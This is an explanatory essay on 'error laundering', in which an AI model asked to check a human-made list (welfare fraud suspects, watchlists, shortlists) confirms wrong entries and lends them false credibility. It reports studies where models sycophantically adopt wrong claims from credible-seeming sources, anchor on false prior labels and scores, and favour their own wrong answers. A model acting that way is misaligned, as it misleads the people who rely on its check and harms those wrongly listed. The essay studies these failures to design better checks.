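# AI Models as Checkers of Human-Made Lists, and How Earlier Errors Pass Through the Check

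## What it means for a model to check a list that people made

Governments, companies and armies keep lists of suspected fraudsters, watchlist names, job candidates and military targets. People usually start these lists, and some organisations then use an AI model to verify, rank or add detail to them. A model used this way is a *checker*. It may find mistakes, but it may also miss one, and the people who use the list afterwards may then trust that mistake more than they did before because the list appears to have been checked.

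In an invented example, a welfare office's fraud team lists 1,000 people whom it suspects of hiding income while they claim benefits. An analyst adds R. Lindqvist because a payroll file shows someone with the same name and date of birth earning a full wage at a warehouse. The warehouse worker is a different woman with a different national identity number, but the analyst matched the records on name and birth date and copied only the wage into the list. The office then sends the list to a model and instructs it to review each case, write a short reason and give a priority from 1 to 5. Lindqvist's entry says "undeclared wages, 14 months". The model writes that the claimant appears to have concealed long-term employment and gives the case priority 5. A caseworker opens the file, sees that a colleague suspected Lindqvist and that the review agreed, and stops the payments.

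Only the analyst got a fact wrong. The model had no identity numbers to compare. The caseworker could have looked them up but didn't, because the case had already gone through review. This is *error laundering*, in which an error already in a list survives a check and people then trust it more than before. The definition requires that added trust. If the caseworker had given the review no weight, the check would only have wasted money.

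### Verifying, ranking, enriching

To *verify* a list is to ask whether each entry belongs on it. Unlike in the other two jobs, "no" is an ordinary answer. But the question can be narrower than it looks. "Does this row match the payroll file?" and "Is this claimant the person in the payroll file?" both sound like verification, but Lindqvist's row passes if the office asks only the first question.

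To *rank* a list is to order or score its entries. Someone who asks for a ranking assumes that every entry belongs on the list and wants to know which to deal with first. A doubtful entry may end up near the bottom, which helps if nobody acts on the lowest entries, but a person ranked low on a list of suspects is still listed as a suspect. Errors also don't reliably rank low. Lindqvist's row combines one woman's benefits with another woman's wages, so it looks worse than the rows of many people who did cheat.

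*Enriching* means adding detail to entries, such as a summary, a reason or a priority, without being asked whether they belong on the list. The welfare office called its request a review, but it asked the model only for a reason and a priority. Enriching also produces the text that a busy caseworker is most likely to read, so it can do the most to make an entry look well founded even though it involves the least checking.

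### Wrong inclusions and wrong omissions

Lindqvist's entry is a *wrong inclusion*, meaning that it should not be on the list. A *wrong omission* is something that should be on the list and isn't. Suppose her neighbour really is hiding a second wage, but no analyst ever came across him. None of the 1,000 rows the checker receives contains any information about him, so the checker can't find him, however carefully it reads them. To find him, the model would need the material the team used to make the list, such as the full register of claimants and the payroll file, and it would then be making the list again.

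Lists of well-known things are a partial exception. A model given a list of European Union member states without Malta may well point out the gap, because it can compare the list with the membership it learned in training. But training will not have supplied the names of everyone in one town with an undeclared job.

A model that checks only the list can remove entries but can't add missing ones. If it removes a correct entry, it creates a new omission. Whether wrong inclusions or omissions do more harm depends on the list. A watchlist harms people who are wrongly included, while a hiring shortlist often harms good applicants whom an earlier screen dropped and whose CVs never reach the model. An employer could truthfully say that AI had reviewed every name on the shortlist, but that review would not restore the applicants who had been wrongly dropped.

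### Where the laundering metaphor comes from

In *The Moral Economy of Tech* (Idle Words, 2016), his panel remarks to social scientists in Berkeley, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski argued that his profession wanted control without responsibility. People could accuse programmers of manipulating an algorithm for their own benefit, so he thought programmers had turned to machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from data. "Machine learning is like money laundering for bias," he said. In his view, its clean-looking mathematics makes the status quo seem logically inevitable. He was still using the line when Willison (2019) quoted him applying it to businesses that dislike limits on discrimination and lending and would like to blame an algorithm.

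The related word "mathwashing" was also in use in 2016, when Fred Benenson, formerly head of data at the crowdfunding company Kickstarter, gave an interview about it that he lists on his website. In *Always beware of mathwashing!*, Fioretti (2020) quotes an unnamed source that defines it as the common but mistaken belief that algorithms are neutral because they involve mathematics, and that organisations can therefore hide behind them.

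Neither remark explains what laundering is, but *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, by the philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham, does. A money launderer mixes illegal cash with the takings of a lawful business until nobody can tell them apart. People can do something similar with responsibility. The paper's example is the head of a university department who wants to abolish a subject, appoints a committee knowing how it will decide, and then tells angry colleagues that the committee did it. In general, someone responsible for a decision gives another person or process a part in causing it, describes that person or process as neutral or reliable, obscures their own role by doing so, and ends up not properly accounting for the result. Rubel and colleagues treat the laundering of bias that Cegłowski describes as one case of this.

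Like the earlier kinds of laundering, error laundering depends on people trusting a process to be reliable. It hides a factual mistake about one entry, whereas Cegłowski had in mind a prejudice and the philosophers a person's responsibility. It also doesn't require anyone to intend it, since the analyst, the caseworker and whoever wrote the instruction to the model all acted in good faith. An error and a person's responsibility can still both be laundered in the same case, for instance if the office answers Lindqvist's complaint by telling her that the AI confirmed the finding.

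### Why a model may go along with the list

A *language model* is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next, then trained further to follow instructions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. A model stores what it retains from training in its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. These hold a great deal about chemistry or the French Revolution, but almost certainly nothing about R. Lindqvist.

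The *prompt* is the text that a person or another program sends to the model. The *context* is everything available to the model when it answers, including the prompt, standing instructions, attached files and the results of any look-ups. In practice, the context is the model's only source of information about a private person. At the welfare office the context was the list, and the model might have caught the mistake if it had also had access to the identity register.

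*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to go along with what the user says or assumes at the cost of accuracy. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) uses a stricter sense, in which a model is sycophantic if it agrees with a claim it knows to be false, but not if it agrees because it doesn't know the fact. By that standard, the model at the welfare office was uninformed. It would have looked sycophantic if the file had contained both identity numbers and the model had recognised the mismatch but endorsed the suspicion anyway.

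Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested how far models accept wrong claims to please the user. They took multiple-choice questions that four frontier models answered correctly, added a statement in favour of a wrong option, and varied its stated source. An apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, swayed the models far more often than the user's own opinion did, and the user swayed them more often than a neutral third party. Telling the model that the user would see its answer, rather than only an independent grader, made little difference. The study used exam questions rather than lists of suspects, but an official list with a fraud team's name on it surely resembles the credible source more than it resembles a user's hunch.

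Using a more stubborn model does not easily solve the problem of earlier errors passing through the check. When Shapira and colleagues mixed wrong suggestions with right ones, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the source of the suggestions was described as trustworthy, they did so 27% and 98% of the time. Opus 5 was harder to mislead but also harder to correct. A checker like that might resist both a false entry in the list and the document that proves it false.

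*Anchoring* is the tendency of a judgment to shift towards a value or label that came first. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) credits the idea to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who in 1974 described how an arbitrary starting value shifts people's later estimates. It also cites recent work that finds similar effects in language models. Anchoring doesn't require anyone to assert anything, so a fraud score of 87 in the next column may be enough to cause it. The *earlier verdict* is the label, score or decision that an entry already carries when the checker receives it. A *blind check* is one made without seeing the earlier verdict. An *induced error* occurs when the checker gets a case right when blind but wrong when it sees a wrong earlier verdict.

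Findings conflict on how strongly anchors affect newer models. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites a comparison of 11 models in which larger models, and models that reason at length before answering, were less susceptible. It also cites work on stronger GPT models in which anchoring persisted despite step-by-step reasoning and instructions to ignore the anchor. Confidence seems to matter too. In the numerical tests that *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* describes, models with low confidence remained susceptible to anchors even when their answers were accurate, while models that were confident but wrong could resist them. A model has little reason to be confident about private individuals, so it may be susceptible to anchoring when it checks lists of them.

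A *false premise* is a wrong claim that a request takes for granted, as in "Summarise how R. Lindqvist concealed her income" when she did not conceal it. According to *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026), many early tests of sycophancy used false premises, giving a model an illogical or inaccurate request and measuring whether it went along with the flaw or corrected it. A request to rank or enrich a list carries a false premise for every wrong entry on it, even though nobody stated those premises as claims.

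*Automation bias* is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough themselves, so here the weakness lies with the caseworker. It can lead her to act on wrong advice, as when she reads "priority 5" and stops the payments, or to overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Error laundering depends heavily on the second kind of mistake. The model's output contained no statement that the two Lindqvists were one person, but the caseworker treated the lack of a warning as a finding that they were.

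### Lists that a machine makes

Public debate about AI and lists has often concerned the opposite arrangement, in which an AI system generates the list and people approve it. The best-known reported case is Israel's Lavender system. An investigation by the Israeli magazine +972, excerpted by Longreads (2024), described an AI system that marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects, and reported that one source normally spent about 20 seconds on each before authorising a bombing. The Israeli military (IDF, 2024) rejects this account and describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence. It says Lavender is not a list of people eligible for attack and cannot by itself justify treating anyone as a target.

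Automation bias is the obvious worry when people check a list that a machine made. When a model checks a list that people made, it may accept their judgments too readily, and people may then trust its check. By contrast, a program that matches names on a passenger list against a watchlist applies a fixed rule and may involve no AI model. Its result can be badly wrong, as the analyst's match on name and birth date was, but the program doesn't write a plausible reason for it.

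### A list of 1,000 entries

Suppose the welfare office's list has 1,000 entries. In 950 of them the person hid income, and in the other 50, including Lindqvist's, the person did not. Nobody at the office knows which entries are wrong or how many are wrong.

Two rates describe how a checker performs on such a list. The *correction rate* is the share of the 50 wrong entries that it flags or puts right. The *false alarm rate* is the share of the 950 correct entries that it wrongly flags. Both are needed, because a checker that flags all 1,000 entries has a correction rate of 100% and one that flags nothing has a false alarm rate of 0%, yet neither is useful. Measuring the correction rate requires knowing where the errors are, so testers plant known mistakes, called *seeded errors*, in a list to see whether the checker finds them. Neither rate counts Lindqvist's neighbour, with his second wage,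 because he is not among the 1,000 entries.

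## How much a second check is worth when it is not independent

Suppose the welfare office sets aside every entry the model flags, treats the rest as confirmed, and acts on them. The important number is then how many confirmed entries are wrong.

Let *e* be the share of wrong entries on the original list, *d* the correction rate and *f* the false alarm rate. The checker misses a share 1 − d of the wrong entries, so the errors it confirms make up e(1 − d) of the original list. It also confirms a share 1 − f of the correct entries, which make up (1 − e)(1 − f) of the list. Dividing the confirmed errors by everything confirmed gives:

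share wrong among confirmed entries = e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

On the office's list, 50 of 1,000 entries are wrong, so e is 5%. An independent checker doesn't rely on the analysts' judgment, and its mistakes are unrelated to theirs. If it has a correction rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 4%, it confirms 10 of the 50 wrong entries and 912 of the 950 correct ones. A checker that relies on the analysts' verdicts flags fewer entries of both kinds, so its rates might be half as high, at 40% and 2%. A checker that cannot tell wrong entries from correct ones flags the same share of each.

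| Checker | Wrong entries flagged | Correct entries flagged | Wrong entries confirmed | All entries confirmed | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (d 80%, f 4%) | 40 | 38 | 10 | 922 | 1.1% |
| Leans on the earlier verdict (d 40%, f 2%) | 20 | 19 | 30 | 961 | 3.1% |
| Cannot tell right from wrong (d 4%, f 4%) | 2 | 38 | 48 | 960 | 5.0% |

The result is easier to see in odds. Before the check, the odds that an entry is wrong are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. A confirmation multiplies those odds by (1 − d)/(1 − f), which is about 0.21 for the independent checker and 0.61 for the one that relies on the earlier verdict. When d equals f, the factor is 1, so a confirmation gives the office no information.

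The amount of laundering is the difference between the number of mistakes the office expects and the actual number. If the office assumes that its checker is independent, it expects about 10 mistakes among the confirmed entries. There are actually 30 if the checker leans on the earlier verdict, and 48 if the checker is useless. The independent checker also wrongly confirms ten innocent people, who now look guiltier than before, but the office's confidence in the list as a whole would be about right.

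The office would have trouble telling the checkers apart. The leaning checker flags 39 entries and the useless one 40. Investigating every flag would expose the useless checker, because only 2 of its 40 flags are justified, but would not distinguish the leaning checker from the independent one. The independent checker is right in 40 of its 78 flags and the leaning one in 20 of its 39, or 51% in both cases. The errors that distinguish them are among the confirmed entries, which the office does not investigate.

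### Whether the checker should see the earlier verdict

A blind check, the obvious remedy, hides the earlier verdict, which is evidence a rational checker would use. The office's analysts are right 95% of the time, and some of them know things that never reached the file. Suppose a file is so thin that it fits an honest claimant as well as a dishonest one. A blind checker can only call it a toss-up. A checker that saw the verdict and knew the analysts' record would put the chance that the entry is correct at 95%, which is right if analysts are as reliable on thin files as on others. On the same assumption, a blind checker that flagged every such file would raise 19 false alarms for each real mistake.

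This is a good reason to use the verdict, but it doesn't make the checker's answer a separate confirmation. On the thin file, the checker is only passing on the analyst's 95%. A caseworker who takes it for a new finding will multiply the analyst's odds of 19 to 1 by another 19 to 1 and get 361 to 1, or about 99.7%. The check added no evidence, so the chance of a mistake is still one in 20.

The argument also assumes that the checker gives the earlier verdict its proper weight. Anchoring and sycophancy are reasons to doubt that a language model will. Experiments have measured how much a model's judgment shifts toward a wrong verdict when it is shown one.

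An office can get both benefits by asking the checker twice. The checker first answers without seeing the earlier verdict, and the office saves that answer. The checker then sees the verdict and may revise. The revised answer may be the better guide to what to do, but the blind answer is the one the caseworker can count alongside the analyst's opinion. Keeping the checker blind takes some effort, because a heading such as "suspected fraud cases" reveals the earlier verdict on every person in the file, even if the office has deleted the column that states it.

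### Fingerprint examiners who knew the answer

In 2004, the FBI mistakenly used a fingerprint match to link Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, to train bombings in Madrid that had killed about 200 people. The FBI already required a second check of fingerprint matches at the time. The US Department of Justice's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, reconstructs the mistake in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006).

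Spanish police had found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators. The FBI searched for it in databases holding the prints of more than 47 million people, using a program that ranks stored prints by similarity and leaves the decision to an examiner. Mayfield's print ranked fourth of 20 candidates. An examiner decided that the print from the bag was his, a second examiner who knew of that decision verified it, and a unit chief agreed. On 13 April the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative. The FBI stood by its result and arrested Mayfield on 6 May. On 19 May a court-appointed expert also attributed the print to Mayfield, and on the same day the Spanish police told the FBI that it belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General later recorded that Mayfield had spent 14 days in custody and that the FBI formally apologised.

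Four experts had agreed on the wrong man. The Office of the Inspector General did not find enough evidence that the verifier erred because he knew the first result, although several of the outside specialists whom the FBI consulted afterwards blamed that knowledge. The verifier declined to be interviewed and had left no notes on his reasoning, and colleagues said that another examiner's opinion would not have swayed him. The court's expert, who had no reason to fear contradicting a colleague at the FBI, also identified the wrong man.

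Other evidence still made the inspectors doubt the procedure. The unit chief admitted that his respect for the two examiners had biased his own review. He also said that since taking the post in 2001 he had never had to settle a case in which a verifier refused to agree, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. This long record of agreement could mean that the first examiners made almost no mistakes because they knew someone would check their work, or that the check had a correction rate close to zero.

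The court's expert presumably knew the FBI's conclusion, since the court had asked him to review it. But he also examined the same prints as the FBI, and ten features of the print from the bag did match Mayfield's finger. A search through millions of prints tends to find the closest lookalikes, and Daoud's prints were not in the database. Anyone comparing the two prints would have seen the resemblance, even without knowing anyone else's conclusion. The FBI examiners then made the error worse by reading further features into blurred parts of the print because Mayfield's finger had them, which the inspectors called circular reasoning.

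Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, used a well-known FBI error to test how expectations can affect an examiner's judgment. They recruited five fingerprint experts with an average of 17 years' experience, who had agreed to be tested at some unannounced time in the next 12 months. For each expert, they retrieved a pair of prints that the same expert had declared a match in real casework in 2000. Two other experts, who knew nothing of the study, confirmed that all five pairs matched. A colleague then gave each participant their own old pair, said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case, and asked for a judgment based on the prints alone. Three of the five now said the prints did not match, one said there was too little information to decide, and one again judged them a match.

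Five people is a small sample, and no comparison group re-examined its old prints without the story. Examiners do contradict themselves unprompted. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) cite a study in which the same examiners reached different conclusions on the same prints about 10% of the time. But if each participant had a 10% chance of changing their mind, four or more out of five would do so in only about one in 2,200 such experiments. Ordinary inconsistency therefore explains the result poorly, unless these prints were much harder than usual. A better objection is that the story was a far stronger hint than a colleague's signature, and it favored rejecting a match, whereas a signature favors accepting one. The experiment shows that expectations can overturn an expert's reading of a print, but not how often they do so in routine verification.

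The inspectors recommended that examiners record the features of a crime-scene print before fully comparing it with a suspect's. To avoid wasted work on database searches, an examiner could glance through the candidates first, set a promising one aside, and finish the notes before returning to it. Forensic scientists call the general method *sequential unmasking*. The examiner commits to an interpretation of the evidence alone before receiving further information step by step, so that any later change of mind is visible.

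The Office of the Inspector General also supported *blind verification*, in which the verifier does not know whether anyone has already declared a match. An FBI review team had proposed one blind verification per laboratory report, using decoy prints, with up to a tenth of the packages containing no match. The Office thought verifiers would recognise the blind check and could relax on the others. It preferred to slip non-matching prints into a small share of all verifications and have someone other than the first examiner choose them. One of its consultants pointed out that decoys close enough to be challenging are rare. The Office also questioned the rule that sent every refused verification to a supervisor as a dispute, since it might let a colleague talk the verifier into agreeing. It suggested that new examiners redo the comparison instead.

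Most of this also applies to the welfare office. It could give the model each person's records without the analyst's note, save the answer, and reveal the note afterwards. It could also mix in claimants whom nobody suspects, so that the model can't infer guilt from a person's presence in the file.

### Separate checks that share a source

None of that would have helped Lindqvist, because a model that had neither the accusation nor the identity numbers would still have found a benefit claimant with a full wage from a warehouse. Like the court's expert, a blind checker can be independent of the people who made the first judgment but still rely on the same misleading evidence.

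Intelligence analysts call a version of this problem *circular reporting*, in which one claim arrives by several routes and each looks like a separate source. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US agencies received reports from a foreign intelligence service about a supposed deal for Iraq to buy uranium from Niger. Later they received copies of documents describing the same deal. The earlier reports had drawn on those documents, so treating the two as separate evidence would have meant counting one source twice. In March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency announced that the documents were not authentic.

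The same thing can happen in software. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a program that calculated each statistic from a satellite catalogue in two ways to guard against error. The two calculations used different programming languages and data structures, and they agreed on seven published counts. Three of those counts were wrong, one of them by a factor of more than four. Both calculations used the same definitions, which the developers had written after misreading the catalogue's status codes. When the developers corrected the definitions from the documentation, they misread two codes again, and the checks they had added to prevent a repeat did not catch the mistake. A line-by-line reading of the catalogue's own definitions exposed it. The paper recommends listing everything that two checks share and comparing each item with the original source. At the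 welfare office, that would mean comparing the row with the payroll file and the identity register, however many models had already read the row.

### Adding a second model

An office that distrusts one model might add a second from a different company and treat their agreement as confirmation. The second model helps less when both make the same mistakes, which happens often.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random mistakes would have matched a third of the time. In a set of 349 models, where most questions had more options, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and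 so did more accurate models, even after controlling for company. When one model graded others, it overrated the weaker ones because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given that answer itself. A model checking a list can confirm a wrong entry in the same way, even if it doesn't defer to the person who wrote the entry.

The effective number of judges measures this overlap. If *n* judges have errors with an average correlation of *ρ* (0 if their errors are unrelated, 1 if they are identical), together they provide about as much information as n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured this for models choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and were each right 91 to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together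 they were worth about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated.

Adding a more independent judge is worthwhile only if that judge is also accurate enough. Weaker models made more distinctive mistakes, and when Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small open ones, the panel was worth 3.8 independent judges on the same test. But its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed panel did better, with 71% right compared with 68% for the three models.

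Even a unanimous vote can be much less reliable than it would be if the checkers' errors were independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, 99.99% of those unanimous answers would have been right. Only 90.9% were, which is about one mistake in 11 answers instead of one in 10,000. The study counted the majority view of 100 people as correct, and people disagree on many of the items, so a few of the models' mistakes may be defensible readings.

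A checker of a different design can still repeat the first checker's mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this with "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. They took 84 of the most confident errors made by one decision model, Jev, and checked how three ordinary language models had judged the same cases. The language models gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%), where independent errors would have given about 50%. For another decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figure was 86.5% against an expected 48%. Rao and Callison-Burch also simulated a system in which a decision model passed its uncertain cases to one of these language models. The system never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points, even with the cut-off chosen in hindsight. The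 labels also need some caution, because human raters had disagreed among themselves on 62 of the 72 confident Jev errors that several people had rated.

In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, a panel of 21 model and prompt combinations outperformed every individual judge, even though it was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. Hossain and colleagues found almost no such advantage among leading models, whose errors were about as correlated across companies as within one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a majority vote cannot identify which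 model is right.

These studies mostly concern answers and ratings. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) comes closer to checking a list, because Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts and counted how many the reviewers found. Two reviews by the model that had written the material, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors. One such review plus one by GPT-5.4, a model from another company, found 56.7%, which still missed more than two errors in five. The improvement may not come from combining different models, because two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair. GPT-5.4 may simply have been a better reviewer. Song also could not confirm where some of the same-model records came from, and excluded one run for that reason.

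The case against having a model check its own work is firmer. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models judged wrong answers that six different models had given to questions about medical images. Without being told which model had written each answer, they accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models. If the welfare office's model writes the reason for suspecting someone, a different model or a person should review that reason.

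The formula shows how much shared mistakes reduce the value of a second check. Suppose the independent checker has finished, leaving 10 wrong entries among 922, and the office runs a second model with the same overall rates over what remains. If the second model catches 80% of those ten errors, 2 wrong entries remain among 878, or 0.2%. But the first model missed all ten, and they may be hard for the second model too. If it misses nine of them, 9 wrong entries remain among 885, or 1.0%, down from 1.1% before the second check. In either case, it also raises 36 more false alarms. How much a second model helps therefore depends on its correction rate on the errors that the first one missed, which is likely to be lower than its rate on the whole list.

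## What happens when the model can see the earlier verdict

Researchers can measure how much an earlier verdict influences a model by giving the model the same case and evidence twice, with the verdict attached only the second time. A consistent difference between the answers must come from the verdict, because nothing else has changed. Researchers can also reverse the verdict, for instance from "match" to "no match", or keep the verdict and change only who supposedly gave it.

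Experiments that show a model an earlier verdict usually use wrong or random verdicts, so following them does not make the model more accurate. But nobody tells the model this, so giving the verdict some weight may be reasonable, though it means the second judgment is no longer independent.

### A failing score in the notes

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and their colleagues at the messaging company Infobip tested how seeing an earlier score affects a model's new score (*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, 2026). They set 20 tasks, five each in summarising, code review, creative writing and factual questions, and prepared one middling answer to each. Eight models scored the answers from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4.

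The models scored answers under three conditions. In the first, they were given only the task, the answer and the marking guide. In the second, they were also told in a note that the answer was a revision. In the third, the note also included an attempt number and a "prior score", which was a random number between 0 and 3.99. The prior score was therefore always a fail and was unrelated to the answer. Each model scored each answer 100 times per condition at each of four temperatures (a setting that controls how random a model's output is). Of the 192,000 attempts, 185,271 produced a usable score.

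Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw the failing note than when they saw no note. Claude-4.5-Sonnet's scores fell by 0.71 points on average, GPT-4.1's by 0.41, and Llama-3.3-70B's by only 0.03. Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear change. Many answers scored close to the pass mark, so modest shifts changed decisions. Claude-4.5-Sonnet's pass rate dropped by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14. Scores fell least for code review, by 0.05 points, and by 0.28 to 0.34 points for the other kinds of task.

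The models scored the same 20 answers thousands of times, so the results show precisely how they treat those answers but provide little evidence about other texts. The third condition added an attempt number along with the prior score, so the score may not account for the whole drop. Every prior score was a fail, so the study doesn't show whether an undeserved pass would have raised the new scores as much.

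It is also unclear how much the size of the old score matters. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 5.00 without notes, 4.80 when it knew the text was a revision, and 4.36 when it saw a prior score. A prior score of 1.0 had almost the same effect as one of 3.9. On a summarising task, however, each extra point in the prior score raised GPT-4.1's new score by about 0.27. If merely seeing a bad mark can bias the model, the welfare office would gain little by replacing a fraud score of 87 with a vaguer "medium risk", and would have to remove the column instead.

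### Wrong labels on real messages

Kapetanovic and colleagues then ran a test much closer to checking a list. They took 441 messages from a system that checks marketing campaigns for compliance. People had labelled each message as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older, smaller model, Llama-3-8B, had also labelled them and got 219 right and 222 wrong. The researchers asked GPT-4.1 to judge the messages again.

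GPT-4.1 rechecked the 222 messages that Llama-3-8B had mislabeled. Without seeing the earlier label, it found the right one for 48 messages (21.62%). Telling it that this was a second look made almost no difference (22.97%). When it could see the wrong label, it found the right one for only 25 messages (11.26%).

On the other 219 messages, the researchers attached a randomly chosen wrong label. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these messages correctly when blind. On 17 of those 167 (10.18%), it switched to the wrong label after seeing it, which makes them induced errors. Its accuracy on this half of the data fell from 76.3% to 68.5%.

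The same figures show that many errors get through even when the checker can't see the earlier verdict. Without seeing Llama-3-8B's labels, GPT-4.1 gave 146 of the 222 messages the same wrong label. When it could see them, that number rose to 181. Hiding the label is worthwhile, but here it would have prevented only 35 of the 181 repeated errors. The rest, about four-fifths, would have got through anyway because the two models made the same mistakes.

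GPT-4.1 was hardly fit for this job. Its blind answers were right for 215 of the 441 messages, slightly fewer than Llama-3-8B's 219. If the company had trusted only the 313 labels on which the two models agreed, 146 of them (47%) would have been wrong, compared with 50% of all labels before the check.

The test also leaves out the benefit of showing a verdict. The researchers attached only wrong labels, but most verdicts on a typical list are right, and a right label would presumably have helped GPT-4.1 avoid some of its own mistakes. The study therefore measures the harm done by showing wrong labels, not whether an office's checker does better overall when it can see the labels.

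### Warnings and step-by-step reasoning

The simplest remedy would be to leave the verdict in place and tell the model to ignore it. Kapetanovic and colleagues tried this by telling the model to disregard any prior scores, attempt numbers or revision notes. They also tried asking it to reason step by step through each criterion before answering. The results for the compliance messages are below.

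| Instruction to GPT-4.1 | Llama-3-8B's errors corrected, label hidden | Llama-3-8B's errors corrected, label visible | Correct when blind, then switched to the attached wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21.6% | 11.3% | 17 of 167 (10.2%) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 36.9% | 22.5% | 20 of 149 (13.4%) |
| Warning | 29.7% | 22.5% | 7 of 163 (4.3%) |

The warning worked well against randomly chosen labels, cutting induced errors by more than half. GPT-4.1's accuracy on those messages was 74.4% whether or not a wrong label was visible. The warning worked less well against Llama-3-8B's own errors, where the visible label still reduced corrections from 29.7% to 22.5%. One likely reason is that a real mistake tends to fall on a message that is easy to misread, so the wrong label looks plausible, while a random label is often easy to reject. An office should expect the weaker result, because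 lists contain real mistakes.

Step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4.1 more likely to depart from the earlier label, but not much more accurate. It corrected more of Llama-3-8B's errors, but its blind accuracy on the messages Llama-3-8B had labelled correctly fell from 76.3% to 68.0%. Over all 441 messages, its blind accuracy was 52%, compared with 49% under the standard instruction.

Neither instruction helped with numerical scores. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested both on a single summarising task, again with GPT-4.1. A failing prior score lowered the new score by 0.43 points under the standard instruction, by 0.46 with the warning and by 0.63 with step-by-step reasoning. With the warning, it no longer mattered how low the prior score was, but the presence of one still lowered the new score by almost half a point. Step-by-step reasoning widened the gap because it raised the scores that GPT-4.1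 gave without notes and did not change the others.

Results from one task and one set of messages, both with the same model, are not enough to show which instruction is better, and Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend neither for general use. They advise removing irrelevant verdicts from the prompt where the workflow allows, and otherwise testing any remedy on the model and task in question.

### Deciding whether two records describe the same thing

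R. Lindqvist got onto the list because an analyst treated two women's records as one person's. Computer scientists use the term *entity alignment* for deciding whether records in different databases describe the same thing. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) examined how well language models check an alignment program's decisions.

The experiment used three prompts. A detailed prompt showed the model the program's decision, "match" or "non-match", and led it through eight steps before it scored the decision from 0 to 10. This prompt told the model to use only the supplied evidence and to consider whether the decision would hold if anonymous codes replaced the names. A minimal prompt also showed the decision but asked only for a score. The third prompt left the decision out and asked the model how confident it was that the two records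 described the same thing. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7 judged records from two pairs of general databases (DBpedia with Wikidata, and DBpedia with YAGO) and one pair of medical vocabularies.

Ravideshik and Kejriwal report discrimination, the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen right decision above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. With the decision visible, discrimination ranged from 0.12 to 0.87, and the detailed prompt did not fix the problem. With the decision hidden, the equivalent figure, for telling matches from non-matches, was 0.98 to 1.00 for one alignment program, NeuSymEA, and 0.93 to 0.95 on the medical records. But on DBpedia and YAGO, where names are nearly identical, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did about as well as guessing on the output of another program, EasyEA, even with the decision hidden.

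The low figures in this contrast are probably misleading. Ravideshik and Kejriwal made their non-matches by pairing records at random, so nearly every "non-match" decision was obviously right. They take the higher scores for these decisions as a sign of anchoring, but a good judge that wasn't anchored should score them higher too.

Their detailed results also fit poorly with the measure they describe. For EasyEA on DBpedia and Wikidata, the figures for GPT-4o-mini imply that at most about 255 of the 500 decisions were counted as right. The number should be about 450, since nearly all of the 250 non-matches were right and EasyEA finds the correct match about 80% of the time. The scoring may have treated every match as right and every non-match as wrong. If so, a figure below 0.5 means only that the judge was more confident about the non-matches. Ravideshik and Kejriwal also point out that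 the prompt without the decision changes the task, so the better results cannot be attributed to hiding the label alone.

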